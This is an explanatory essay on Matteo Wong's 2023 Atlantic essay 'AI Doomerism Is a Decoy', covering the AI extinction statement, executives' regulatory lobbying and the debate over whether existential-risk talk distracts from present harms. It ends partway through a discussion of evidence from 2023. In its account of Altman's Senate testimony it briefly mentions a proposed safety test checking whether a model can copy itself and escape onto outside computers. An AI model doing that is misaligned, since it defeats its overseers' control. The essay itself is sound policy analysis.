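# Matteo Wong's "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy" (The Atlantic, 2023)

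## The 2023 extinction statement and Wong's argument against it

"AI Doomerism Is a Decoy" is an essay by the journalist Matteo Wong that The Atlantic published on 2 June 2023. It also circulated under the headline *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*. Wong was replying to a one-sentence warning about artificial intelligence that hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures had signed three days earlier. He argued that the warning advertised the products of the companies whose leaders had signed it, helped those companies shape their own regulation, and drew attention away from harm AI systems were already causing. The Los Angeles Times (2023) had raised the question of a marketing ploy on the day the warning came out, and Wong combined this suspicion with others in a single argument.

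### The statement and the people who signed it

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published its *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement) on 30 May 2023. In a single 22-word sentence, its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no forecast, no account of how AI might kill everyone and no policy.

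The organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted experts to know how many others shared the worry. They were franker in *Statement on AI Extinction*, which they posted the same day on a forum of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe). They wrote that they hoped to move the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming like cranks.

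Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio head the list of signatories. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did Yann LeCun, the Meta scientist who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio. Morozov (2023), in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, put the number of signatories at more than 350.

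Wong describes the signatories as "AI executives, researchers, and other tech and business figures". That leaves out a good part of the list, including people who do not sell AI. University professors make up much of the list, which also includes the climate writer Bill McKibben, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

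The organisers also acknowledged the harm that AI systems already do, and in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) they called it crucial to address. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks before turning to the threat from future systems. But the 22-word statement, which is what most people saw, mentions extinction as the only AI risk.

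### The weeks before

OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success set off a rush of investment and rival products. In March 2023, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to work on the next generation of systems. Altman did not sign, and complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). The May statement had even less nuance, but it included no demands on his company.

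Between the two, executives went on what Wong describes as a tour of several weeks, calling for limited regulation. Altman and other chief executives visited the White House early in May. According to Fortune's (2023) report on the Senate hearing that followed, US agencies promised to crack down on AI products that break existing civil rights and consumer protection laws.

That hearing, on 16 May, matters most for the essay. In testimony published in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency to grant and revoke licences for developing AI above a certain scale of capability, a set of safety tests, and audits by independent experts. One of the tests would check whether a model can copy itself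 and escape onto outside computers.

Extinction came up only indirectly at the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. He talked about jobs in reply. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. When pressed, Altman said that his industry might do significant harm to the world and that the technology "can go quite wrong". Wong calls the testimony a toned-down version of the extinction statement, and the transcript supports that description.

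Within days, Altman and two colleagues published a blog post proposing an international inspectorate for "superintelligence efforts", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (quoted in the International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed a licensing agency on 25 May. The extinction statement appeared five days later.

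### The warning as an advertisement

Wong first argues that the statement assumes, without saying so, that AI is bound to become terrifyingly capable. Anyone who repeats the warning also spreads this assumption. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told him that the talk of extinction makes the product seem "so powerful it might eliminate humanity". Wong calls this "a tacit advertisement". Investors hear that a handful of companies control something on the scale of fire or nuclear fission, and conclude that they should invest.

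The second benefit he sees is protection from blame, because a company that has publicly begged for regulation can point to that when something goes wrong. He thinks the executives copied the crisis communications of tobacco companies, oil magnates and Facebook. In one of Wong's two examples, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that he would welcome "the right regulation", and Meta's platforms then, in Wong's judgement, failed badly at limiting misinformation about elections and the pandemic. In the other, Sam Bankman-Fried asked Congress for clear rules on cryptocurrencies in early 2022, and by the end of the year police had arrested him for fraud.

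These cases show that a plea for regulation is easy to make and doesn't prove good faith, but not that the next person to make one is acting in bad faith. Bankman-Fried's crime was stealing, which has little to do with what he told Congress about rules. The advertising argument is sounder, because a frightening description of a product can attract investors whatever the speaker intends, though Wong offers no evidence on whether it did.

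### Science fiction and present harms

An advertisement may be truthful, so Wong also needs to argue against the warning itself. He states flatly that the supposed AI apocalypse "remains science fiction". He cites Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. She called the extinction story a "ghost story" that people were using to "hijack attention" from the real problem for regulators. Wong also writes that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had improved on its predecessors only incrementally. Whittaker attributed the improvement to more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), not to any fundamental change in how the systems work.

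This is the weakest part of the essay. Wong argues that nothing "on offer" from Microsoft or Google could end civilisation, but the Center for AI Safety had warned about "advanced, future AI systems", and Hinton and Bengio were not claiming that GPT-4 would kill anyone. To answer them, Wong would have to show that progress will stop or slow. He reports that many of the experts he spoke to doubted how far AI would advance, but his only argument for this doubt is Whittaker's remark. Her remark does not settle the question, because systems can become much more capable through scale alone. Two years later, the subheading of Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) described the same warnings as "harder to dismiss".

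He is on firmer ground with the next point, which does not depend on any forecast. AI "need not advance at all to hurt people". His catalogue includes:

- facial recognition that misidentifies people by race and gender, biased medical diagnoses and sexist recruiting software;
- accusations of copyright infringement over training data, and of labour violations in the making of the models;
- financial scams and non-consensual pornography made with synthetic media.

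Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow who studies algorithmic bias, made what later writers would call the distraction argument. She said the "sci-fi narrative" "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start ...". She also said that people listen when Altman speaks. Wong adds that the distraction works because present harms fall mainly on marginalised people, whom the powerful find easy to ignore, while the end of civilisation would hurt the privileged as well.

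Wong frames the dispute as one over which harm deserves the most concern, who is at risk, and how to prevent it. He also says that both Altman and the senators treated the risks as "potential downsides" that had yet to occur. That is fair to Altman, who used the phrase, but too strong a claim about the senators. Blumenthal listed housing discrimination, harassment and voice-cloning fraud as things "we've seen" already, and Senator Alex Padilla spoke of known harms and biases in the tools then in use.

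### Altman in Washington and in London

The essay's best evidence is what Altman did when a government took up his invitation. Eight days after the Senate hearing, reporters in London asked him about the AI Act, which the European Union was then drafting. He said, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, TIME). He objected to the draft's category of "high risk" systems because lawmakers might put ChatGPT and GPT-4 in it, which would subject OpenAI to additional safety requirements.

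Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, quickly replied that Europe's rules "cannot be bargained". On 26 May, two days after the London remark, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

Bender told Wong that "some of the actual, sensible regulation is threatening the business model". Her remark applied to the EU draft, which would have made OpenAI disclose details of its training methods and data sources, according to The Verge's *OpenAI says it could 'cease operating' in the EU*. Public documentation of training data is also the first remedy Wong lists.

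Altman's two positions are more consistent than Wong suggests in calling the episode an "apparent about-face". Altman had told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for more powerful future systems, and that the models of the day did not need them. He had also told TIME's reporter that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law and that he found it "not inherently flawed". Wong's essay mentions neither remark. Altman consistently favoured strict rules for systems that nobody had yet built, but resisted them for the product he was selling. Someone who sincerely believed that the danger lay in later models would take this position, and so would a chief executive who wanted to look responsible at no immediate cost to his company. The episode doesn't show which motive he had, but it does show that OpenAI's support for regulation depended heavily on the regulation in question. By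 May 2025, Altman was back before the Senate, stressing that American AI must not be "slowed down" by ill-considered rules, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Who speaks, and what Wong concedes

Wong quotes five critics: Bender, Whittaker, Raji, Albert Fox Cahn and Safiya Noble. Cahn directs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against mass surveillance. Noble, of UCLA, studies the internet and wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*. Bengio and Hendrycks represent the other side as risk advocates (people who argue that existential risk from AI is real and should be a policy priority). An OpenAI spokesperson also emailed a sentence about mitigating "both current and longer-term risks". The critics know a great deal about bias, surveillance and language. But they get most of the space, so their view of how fast AI will improve prevails almost by default, even though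 Bengio has at least as good a claim to be heard on that question.

Still, Wong acknowledges that at least some signatories "do seem to earnestly believe" that superintelligent machines could end humanity. Bengio told him that with an existential risk "we may have one chance, and that's it". Wong also grants that Altman had written about the threat before OpenAI existed, which weakens any theory that he invented it to sell ChatGPT. Hendrycks thought that the executives' signatures might reflect genuine concern, but in the same interview he attacked their companies for running an "arms race" that put development before safety, which suggests that he was not speaking for the industry.

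Bender responded to the charitable reading by asking, "If you think this is so dangerous, why are you still building it?" Wong does not answer her question, but Altman had offered two answers that May. He told Senator Christopher Coons that OpenAI released its systems while they were still weak so that institutions could adjust, because building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once "would not go well". A protester who spoke with him in London said afterwards that Altman did not think anyone could stop the technology's development. The first answer explains why a company would release its systems early, but not why it would build them at all. The second is the familiar argument that AI development is a race, and it is open to Hendrycks's complaint that the companies citing the race are the ones taking part in it.

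### The agency and the alternatives

Wong ends by criticising the remedy that Altman and Microsoft had proposed, a new AI agency. He calls the companies' solutions vague and full of platitudes, and the critics he quotes object to the agency partly because of the time it would take. Whittaker, who had sat through the same conversation in 2015, dismissed the idea as "warmed-up leftovers". Raji thought that a new agency would take "many, many decades" to come close to being realised, and Wong adds that AI could by then be so entrenched that meaningful regulation would be much harder.

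The other objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or agency meant to restrain it. Whittaker went further and spoke of "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", because the people who profit from the technology would shape the agency and hollow it out. Wong saw an early sign of this in the hearing and the White House meeting, where executives told the government how to regulate them. He also noted that the companies had spent many millions of dollars lobbying Congress in the first three months of the year. Licensing can also protect large firms without any sabotage. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* noted that it creates barriers for newcomers, and that Microsoft already had nearly 350 employees specialising in governance.

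Wong would rather see governments require public documentation of training data and model design, hold companies liable when their products produce libel or medical misinformation, pass antitrust legislation, or enforce existing laws on civil rights, intellectual property and consumer protection. Cahn gave the example of a shop whose staff systematically target Black customers, which violates civil rights law, and said it is "no different when an algorithm does it". Enforcing existing laws is attractive because it can begin before Congress agrees on new ones.

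The division between companies and critics was less clear at the hearing. Marcus attacked the industry for "corporate irresponsibility" but also asked for a monitoring agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM was the witness who opposed a new agency. She wanted existing regulators to deal with "real risks right now", which is close to what Wong wants. Microsoft's blueprint also put better enforcement of existing law first and a new agency second, according to The Washington Times (2023). The remedy a speaker prefers is therefore not a reliable sign of whose interests they support.

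Altman was fairly specific about future dangers. He suggested requiring licenses for AI systems above a set amount of computing power or, preferably, for those with capabilities such as helping to create novel biological agents. He was vaguer when senators asked about the present. When asked whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI, he said the question was beyond his area, though he agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility. He called the contents of a privacy law "very far out of my area of expertise", and had to be pressed before he suggested that users should be able to opt out and delete their data. Wong does not mention these exchanges, though they support his argument better than his general charge of platitudes does.

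### Three claims in one essay

The word "decoy" appears only in the headline. It implies that somebody set up the talk of extinction to distract from something else. Whittaker comes close to saying this, and Wong writes of a "regulatory charade", but most of the body is about how the warnings benefit the companies and affect public attention. None of the body's three claims requires a deliberate trick, so Bengio's evident sincerity does not refute them, though anyone who has read only the headline will think it does.

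Wong argues that an AI apocalypse is science fiction and that AI systems were improving only incrementally. He says the extinction warnings benefit the companies by serving as advertising, protecting them from blame and helping them shape regulation. He also argues that the warnings distract the public and lawmakers from present harms.

Wong runs together the claims that the danger is imaginary and that warning of it serves the companies' interest. The order of his paragraphs suggests the inference that, since the danger is imaginary, the companies' interest must explain the warnings. But a firm that makes flood barriers profits from a flood warning, and the warning may still be correct. And even if extinction is a fantasy, talk of it could hurt the companies by frightening their customers or leading to stricter licensing than Altman had in mind.

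The claim about attention is also independent of the other two. If executives gained the investment and goodwill while US agencies kept bringing cases over discriminatory software, as they had promised, the claim about interest would be true and the claim about attention false. Or McKibben and Dennett, who had no AI product to sell, might draw lawmakers away from facial recognition without gaining anything. A danger can distract Congress from other problems whether it is real or imaginary, and Congress may ignore it in either case.

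Wong supports his three claims unevenly. For the claim about interest, he cites Altman's conduct in London, the lobbying money and some suggestive history. For the claim about danger, he has Whittaker's judgement and the general scepticism of the experts he consulted. For the claim about attention, he relies on what Raji and Whittaker told him and gives no count of headlines, bills or research grants.

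## Whether the warnings served the companies, 2023 to 2025

Wong was one of several writers who suspected the companies' motives that week, but others had raised the suspicion before the extinction statement. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had written in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for an executive like Altman. The newspaper's report on the statement quoted him and the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who speculated that the campaign might be connected to the executives' calls for regulation.

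Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* mocked executives for raising the alarm about their own products. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that the warning helped firms like OpenAI "control the narrative" and avoid questions about data consent and the legality of their systems. Bender said the warning looked to her like "a media stunt".

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a more careful version of the charge in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the statement appeared. They accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of some future system wiping out humanity, but they thought the greatest risks had always come from people who control a technology and use it to gather power and wealth. In their view, the executives who signed were best placed to do that, and the regulations those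 executives proposed would "further cement their power". Unlike Wong, Lazar and colleagues did not call the danger imaginary, and their argument would hold even if it were real.

### Sincere signatories

The usual reply is that many signatories, such as the philosophers and economists whom the Center for AI Safety had assembled, had no AI product to sell. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the statement was only a corporate stunt. But *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) notes that well-meaning academics may unintentionally promote corporate interests when they talk about existential risk.

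Economists call this pattern "Baptists and bootleggers", after the Baptists who supported bans on alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers who supported them because they sold alcohol illegally. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, arguing that sincere campaigners convince lawmakers that certain problems matter and industry lobbyists then shape the resulting rules to suit their own interests. On this account, Bengio's warnings could have been sincere and still have helped Altman.

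Altman's record is harder to interpret. The blog post that Blumenthal quoted to him dates from February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. In a post shared on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely traced Altman's later statements. In June 2015, when OpenAI was already being planned, Altman said that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". By November 2023 he no longer thought "we're all going to go extinct". His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction, and the only downside it specifies is change in the labour market.

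Lovely attributes the shift to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allows that Altman may have changed his mind. A commenter under the post suggested that Altman had played up the danger while it brought OpenAI money and support, then played it down once dropping safety became more profitable. Lovely largely agreed this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015. The dates are consistent with both explanations.

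### Fear as advertising

Lovely tested the idea that frightening talk sells AI by collecting public statements from the heads of the largest technology companies. If the idea were right, the people who sell the most AI should give the most frightening warnings, but only Elon Musk had said explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos thought the fear of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, and its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

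Some executives thought the warnings were bad for business. Lovely cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which describes Mark Zuckerberg meeting Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

All this is strong evidence against a plot by Big Tech as a whole, but weaker evidence about OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI was a much younger company with more need to attract capital and staff, and Lovely himself thinks it gained more from the hype than anyone else. Nvidia could also profit from fears that its customers had spread, regardless of Huang's remark about microwaves.

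Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They know of no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase, and they suggest that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the alarm. Uuk has a side in the dispute, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Still, their explanation is simpler and probably accounts for most of the money. Talk of extinction may also have had a smaller effect, but finding it would require asking the investors.

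### Asking for rules as protection from blame

Swoboda and colleagues also compare AI companies with tobacco and energy companies, which typically minimised the risks of their products. Deliberately drawing attention to future catastrophe would be a gamble for an AI company, because it would probably make the public and policymakers more worried about AI in general and lead to more regulation.

This is a fair reply to the idea that executives invented a danger for profit, but it does not quite answer Wong's point. He was writing about companies that welcome regulation in public and resist it in practice, as he thought Facebook had done after 2018. A warning hurts such a company only if strict rules follow, and the company employs lobbyists to prevent them. The comparison with tobacco concerns what companies say about their products, but Wong's charge depends just as much on what they do when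 a legislature tries to regulate them.

A warning may protect a company from blame with the public, but it could make the company easier to blame in court, since a company that predicted a catastrophe can hardly argue afterwards that nobody foresaw it.

In July 2024, whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI preferred to restrict talk of harm rather than exploit it. But a company can do both, by warning of extinction in general terms while discouraging its staff from reporting particular faults. If the allegation is true, that combination is close to what Wong had in mind.

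### OpenAI and the European AI Act

OpenAI's resistance to the EU's AI Act began well before Altman's remark in London. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain the European Commission's records of its dealings with OpenAI. Three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, and worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. An official who knew of the discussions complained that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

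That September OpenAI sent the EU a seven-page white paper. In it, the company conceded that people could put GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to high-risk uses but denied that it was a high-risk system "by itself". OpenAI asked the EU to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It wanted exemptions for some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions. It also wanted to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment, a reasonable request whatever its motives.

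The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment. Providers of large general-purpose models got a shorter list of duties, including preventing illegal content, assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for a lighter burden, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI's paper achieved. OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of policymakers and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

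Perrigo's article came out 18 days after Wong's essay and confirms much of what Wong suspected about OpenAI's attitude toward binding rules. It gives less support to his view that the warnings helped companies shape those rules. In Perrigo's account, OpenAI reassures European officials rather than frightening them, telling them that its precautions are "industry-leading" and that the strictest category is unnecessary. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up the message as "trust us to self-regulate".

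### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was a better test of the executives' sincerity, because it dealt with the kind of catastrophe they had warned about. Senator Scott Wiener's office described its purpose as protecting the public from AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and from chemical, nuclear or biological weapons (*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan for testing a model and managing catastrophic risk. In the version before the Assembly in July 2024, a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance, and the state could have sued companies for large penalties before any harm occurred.

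OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of safe development but argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks. He also warned that state rules would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon's complaint about the protocols and the planned Board of Frontier Models is that a state would be in charge of them.

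Kwon then suggested that states could usefully regulate other harms, including deepfakes and bias in hiring. This does not fit easily with the decoy theory, because OpenAI was asking California to leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and legislate on harms that Wong himself lists.

Anthropic (2024) had taken a different position in a letter of 23 July, offering to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It asked them to eliminate the Frontier Model Division and let each company decide what went into its protocol. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, Anthropic accepted that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe (mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage) if flaws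 in its protocol had materially contributed, even if somebody else had misused the model. A company that wanted its warnings to shield it from blame would probably not have offered to accept this liability.

Other requests look more like ordinary self-interest. Anthropic wanted to remove a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, and to narrow the protection for whistleblowers. The legislature made many of the changes, including removing the Division. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this.

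Google and Meta also sent Senator Scott Wiener letters expressing concern, ThePrint reported. Google executives had signed the extinction statement and Meta's leaders had not, so a signature did not reliably predict how a company would behave. The bill passed the state Senate by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office, and Newsom vetoed it in September. He worried that it would burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation, and objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive as the large ones it covered.

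### Altman's return to the Senate

In 2023, Altman wanted licences for more powerful AI models. Such models had arrived by May 2025, yet Fortune reported that he told senators that month that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down. He may have come to think that the danger was smaller, or the proposed rules worse, than he had expected. But by his 2023 reasoning, the case for licences should have grown stronger as the models became more powerful. His 2025 remarks are therefore harder to reconcile with his 2023 testimony than anything he said in London.

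On 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law, while repeating that it would prefer federal rules. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to endorse the bill, which required the biggest developers to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had written to Newsom in August to urge restraint, according to AINews. Newsom signed SB 53 later in September.

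Anthropic had asked for the same 15-day deadline in 2024, when SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. Wiener said he had based the new bill on the findings of a working group Newsom appointed, so Anthropic may not have been responsible for the deadline. Still, the new law was much closer to Anthropic's proposals than the bill the company had declined to support in July 2024.

### What the companies wanted from a regulator

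*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, describes two meanings of regulatory capture. In the classic model, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established firms support strict rules such as licensing because the rules keep new competitors out. More recent accounts also cover firms that use their influence to weaken or prevent rules.

Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency fits Stigler's model well, but what the companies did afterwards does not. A firm that hopes to capture a regulator needs the regulator to exist, yet Anthropic asked California to scrap the Frontier Model Division, and OpenAI objected to the board meant to replace it. Their opposition supports the charge that they were insincere about wanting regulation, or wanted only rules of their own choosing, but it is poor evidence that they were trying to build an agency to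 use against their rivals.

It doesn't rule this out, however. SB 1047 largely exempted smaller developers, so a leading company that wanted protection from newcomers had no special reason to support it. OpenAI might also have expected a more lenient regulator in Washington. Kwon's letter endorsed a bill to give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, which Anthropic expected to issue non-binding guidance drawing on the institute's work with the companies.

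The companies' record and Whittaker's remark to Wong about hollowing out an agency both fit the second kind of capture much better. Early in 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, most of whom feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Most also thought that US policy on general-purpose AI was not yet captured. For Wei and colleagues, capture requires both industry influence and an outcome against the public interest, so the veto of SB 1047 would count only if the bill was a good one, which the two sides disputed. They also warn that accusations of capture can be self-serving, citing accusers such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Meta's LeCun, who had their own reasons to dislike safety rules.

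To the extent that companies did weaken the rules, they seem to have relied mostly on arguments other than extinction. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and identified 249 instances of tactics that enable capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation. Birhane and colleagues studied press coverage and did not try to measure how much capture had occurred. But they are severe critics of the industry who want the public to treat its influence as an emergency, so they had no motive to play down extinction warnings if companies were using them. Kwon also appeals to innovation and national security in his letter, and mentioning that OpenAI's chief executive had warned of human extinction would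 only have weakened his case.

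## Whether talk of extinction crowded out present harms, 2023 to 2025

Even if the companies gained little from talk of extinction, it may have distracted from the harm their products were already doing. Whittaker and Raji told Wong that it was, and by the end of June 2023 the editors of Nature agreed.

### Nature and Noema

Nature's editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors objected that doomsday talk encourages nations to race to develop AI, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also objected that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate at the expense of everyone else with something to say. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in *Big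 Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had already offered an answer in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), an essay in the magazine Noema. They start from the fact that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose between them. Attention is limited too, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Extinction is so much worse than any other outcome that it can seem to outrank every other problem, however unlikely. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that the mere possibility of hell is reason enough to believe in God. They point out that the world spends little on deflecting asteroids, because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

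They conclude that giving priority to existential risk may hamper work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true", because work on present problems, such as manipulation by chatbots, would also help guard against a rogue system. This is plausible if such a system would develop slowly and with plenty of warning, as they expect, but less plausible if it would develop quickly or with little warning.

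In their Noema essay, Richards and colleagues take a milder position than Wong. They accept that most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere and that some research on existential risk should continue. They object to making extinction a "global priority", the phrase used in the extinction statement. They also grant that talk of rogue superintelligence has one use, drawing the attention of policymakers and the public to AI safety.

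Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the four, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that current problems deserved full attention. So people in the industry, as well as its critics, made the distraction argument. A company that dislikes the idea of licences for powerful models may have its own reasons to talk about present harms instead of extinction.

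### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from Nature's editorial and similar pieces. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets executives dominate public debate on AI policy while they call for self-regulation;
- it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
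- it leads politicians to write laws for AI systems that do not yet exist.

The second premise is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find both premises poorly supported. They accept that investment has grown and that executives are prominent, but they attribute the investment to ChatGPT and the prominence to the executives' existing power and resources. They doubt that the other two effects have occurred. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, because an embarrassing product damages a brand immediately. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content the same season he vetoed SB 1047.

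Against the second premise, they argue that attention and money are not always zero-sum, because a boom in AI investment could pay for work on both present and future risks. They concede that "some" distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction may consider this ineffective.

The first two effects on the list relate more to Wong's claim about interest than to his claim about attention. As for attention, the California examples show that lawmakers kept working on present harms, but can't show whether lawmakers would have done more if SB 1047 had not occupied them for months.

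### A fixed pool or a growing one

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) sets out the underlying disagreement more simply, using two neighbouring fields that draw on the same pool of attention and money. Here the fields are AI safety, which deals mainly with existential risk, and AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms. If the pool is fixed, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains. But AI safety's success may also convince people that the two fields together matter, and so enlarge the pool. AI ethics then gains if the pool grows by more than the amount going to AI safety does.

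Wong and Nature assume that the attention available for AI risks is more or less fixed. But if superintelligence gets policymakers interested in AI safety, as is conceded in the Noema essay, the total could grow. In *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, Daniel Friedrich, a student on an AI governance course, describes a possible example. A group of members of the European Parliament doubted the warnings of existential risk in the March 2023 pause letter, but responded with a letter of their own, which he thinks may have sped up the EU's AI Act.

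Häggström considers it an empirical question whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and says it is premature to assert with certainty that it does. He says that his "true heart" is mostly with AI safety. He reports that he had expected to find each camp accusing the other of stealing attention, but that the calls for the other camp to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

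He is less fair to Wong. He writes that some complaints about distraction come with "conspiracy theories" that people raise AI safety concerns "with the express purpose of distracting from the real issues", and he cites Wong's essay as one of two examples. The term would be fair for the headline, which does suggest such a purpose, but it is too strong for the essay. Whittaker's remark about hijacking attention also suggests that purpose, but Wong himself accuses the executives of self-serving public relations. Wong describes no secret agreement, and he says that some signatories believe what they signed.

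### What happened to attention in 2023

Erich Grunewald was one of the first to look for evidence. His December 2023 study begins with quotations from people making the distraction argument, starting with what Whittaker and Raji told Wong. Grunewald worked in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to the existential risk camp. He complained that both sides had made confident claims about distraction without checking them, and he collected five kinds of evidence.

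He began with President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023. It was the first major Western policy on AI since the warnings had become prominent, and it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, election interference and other present concerns.

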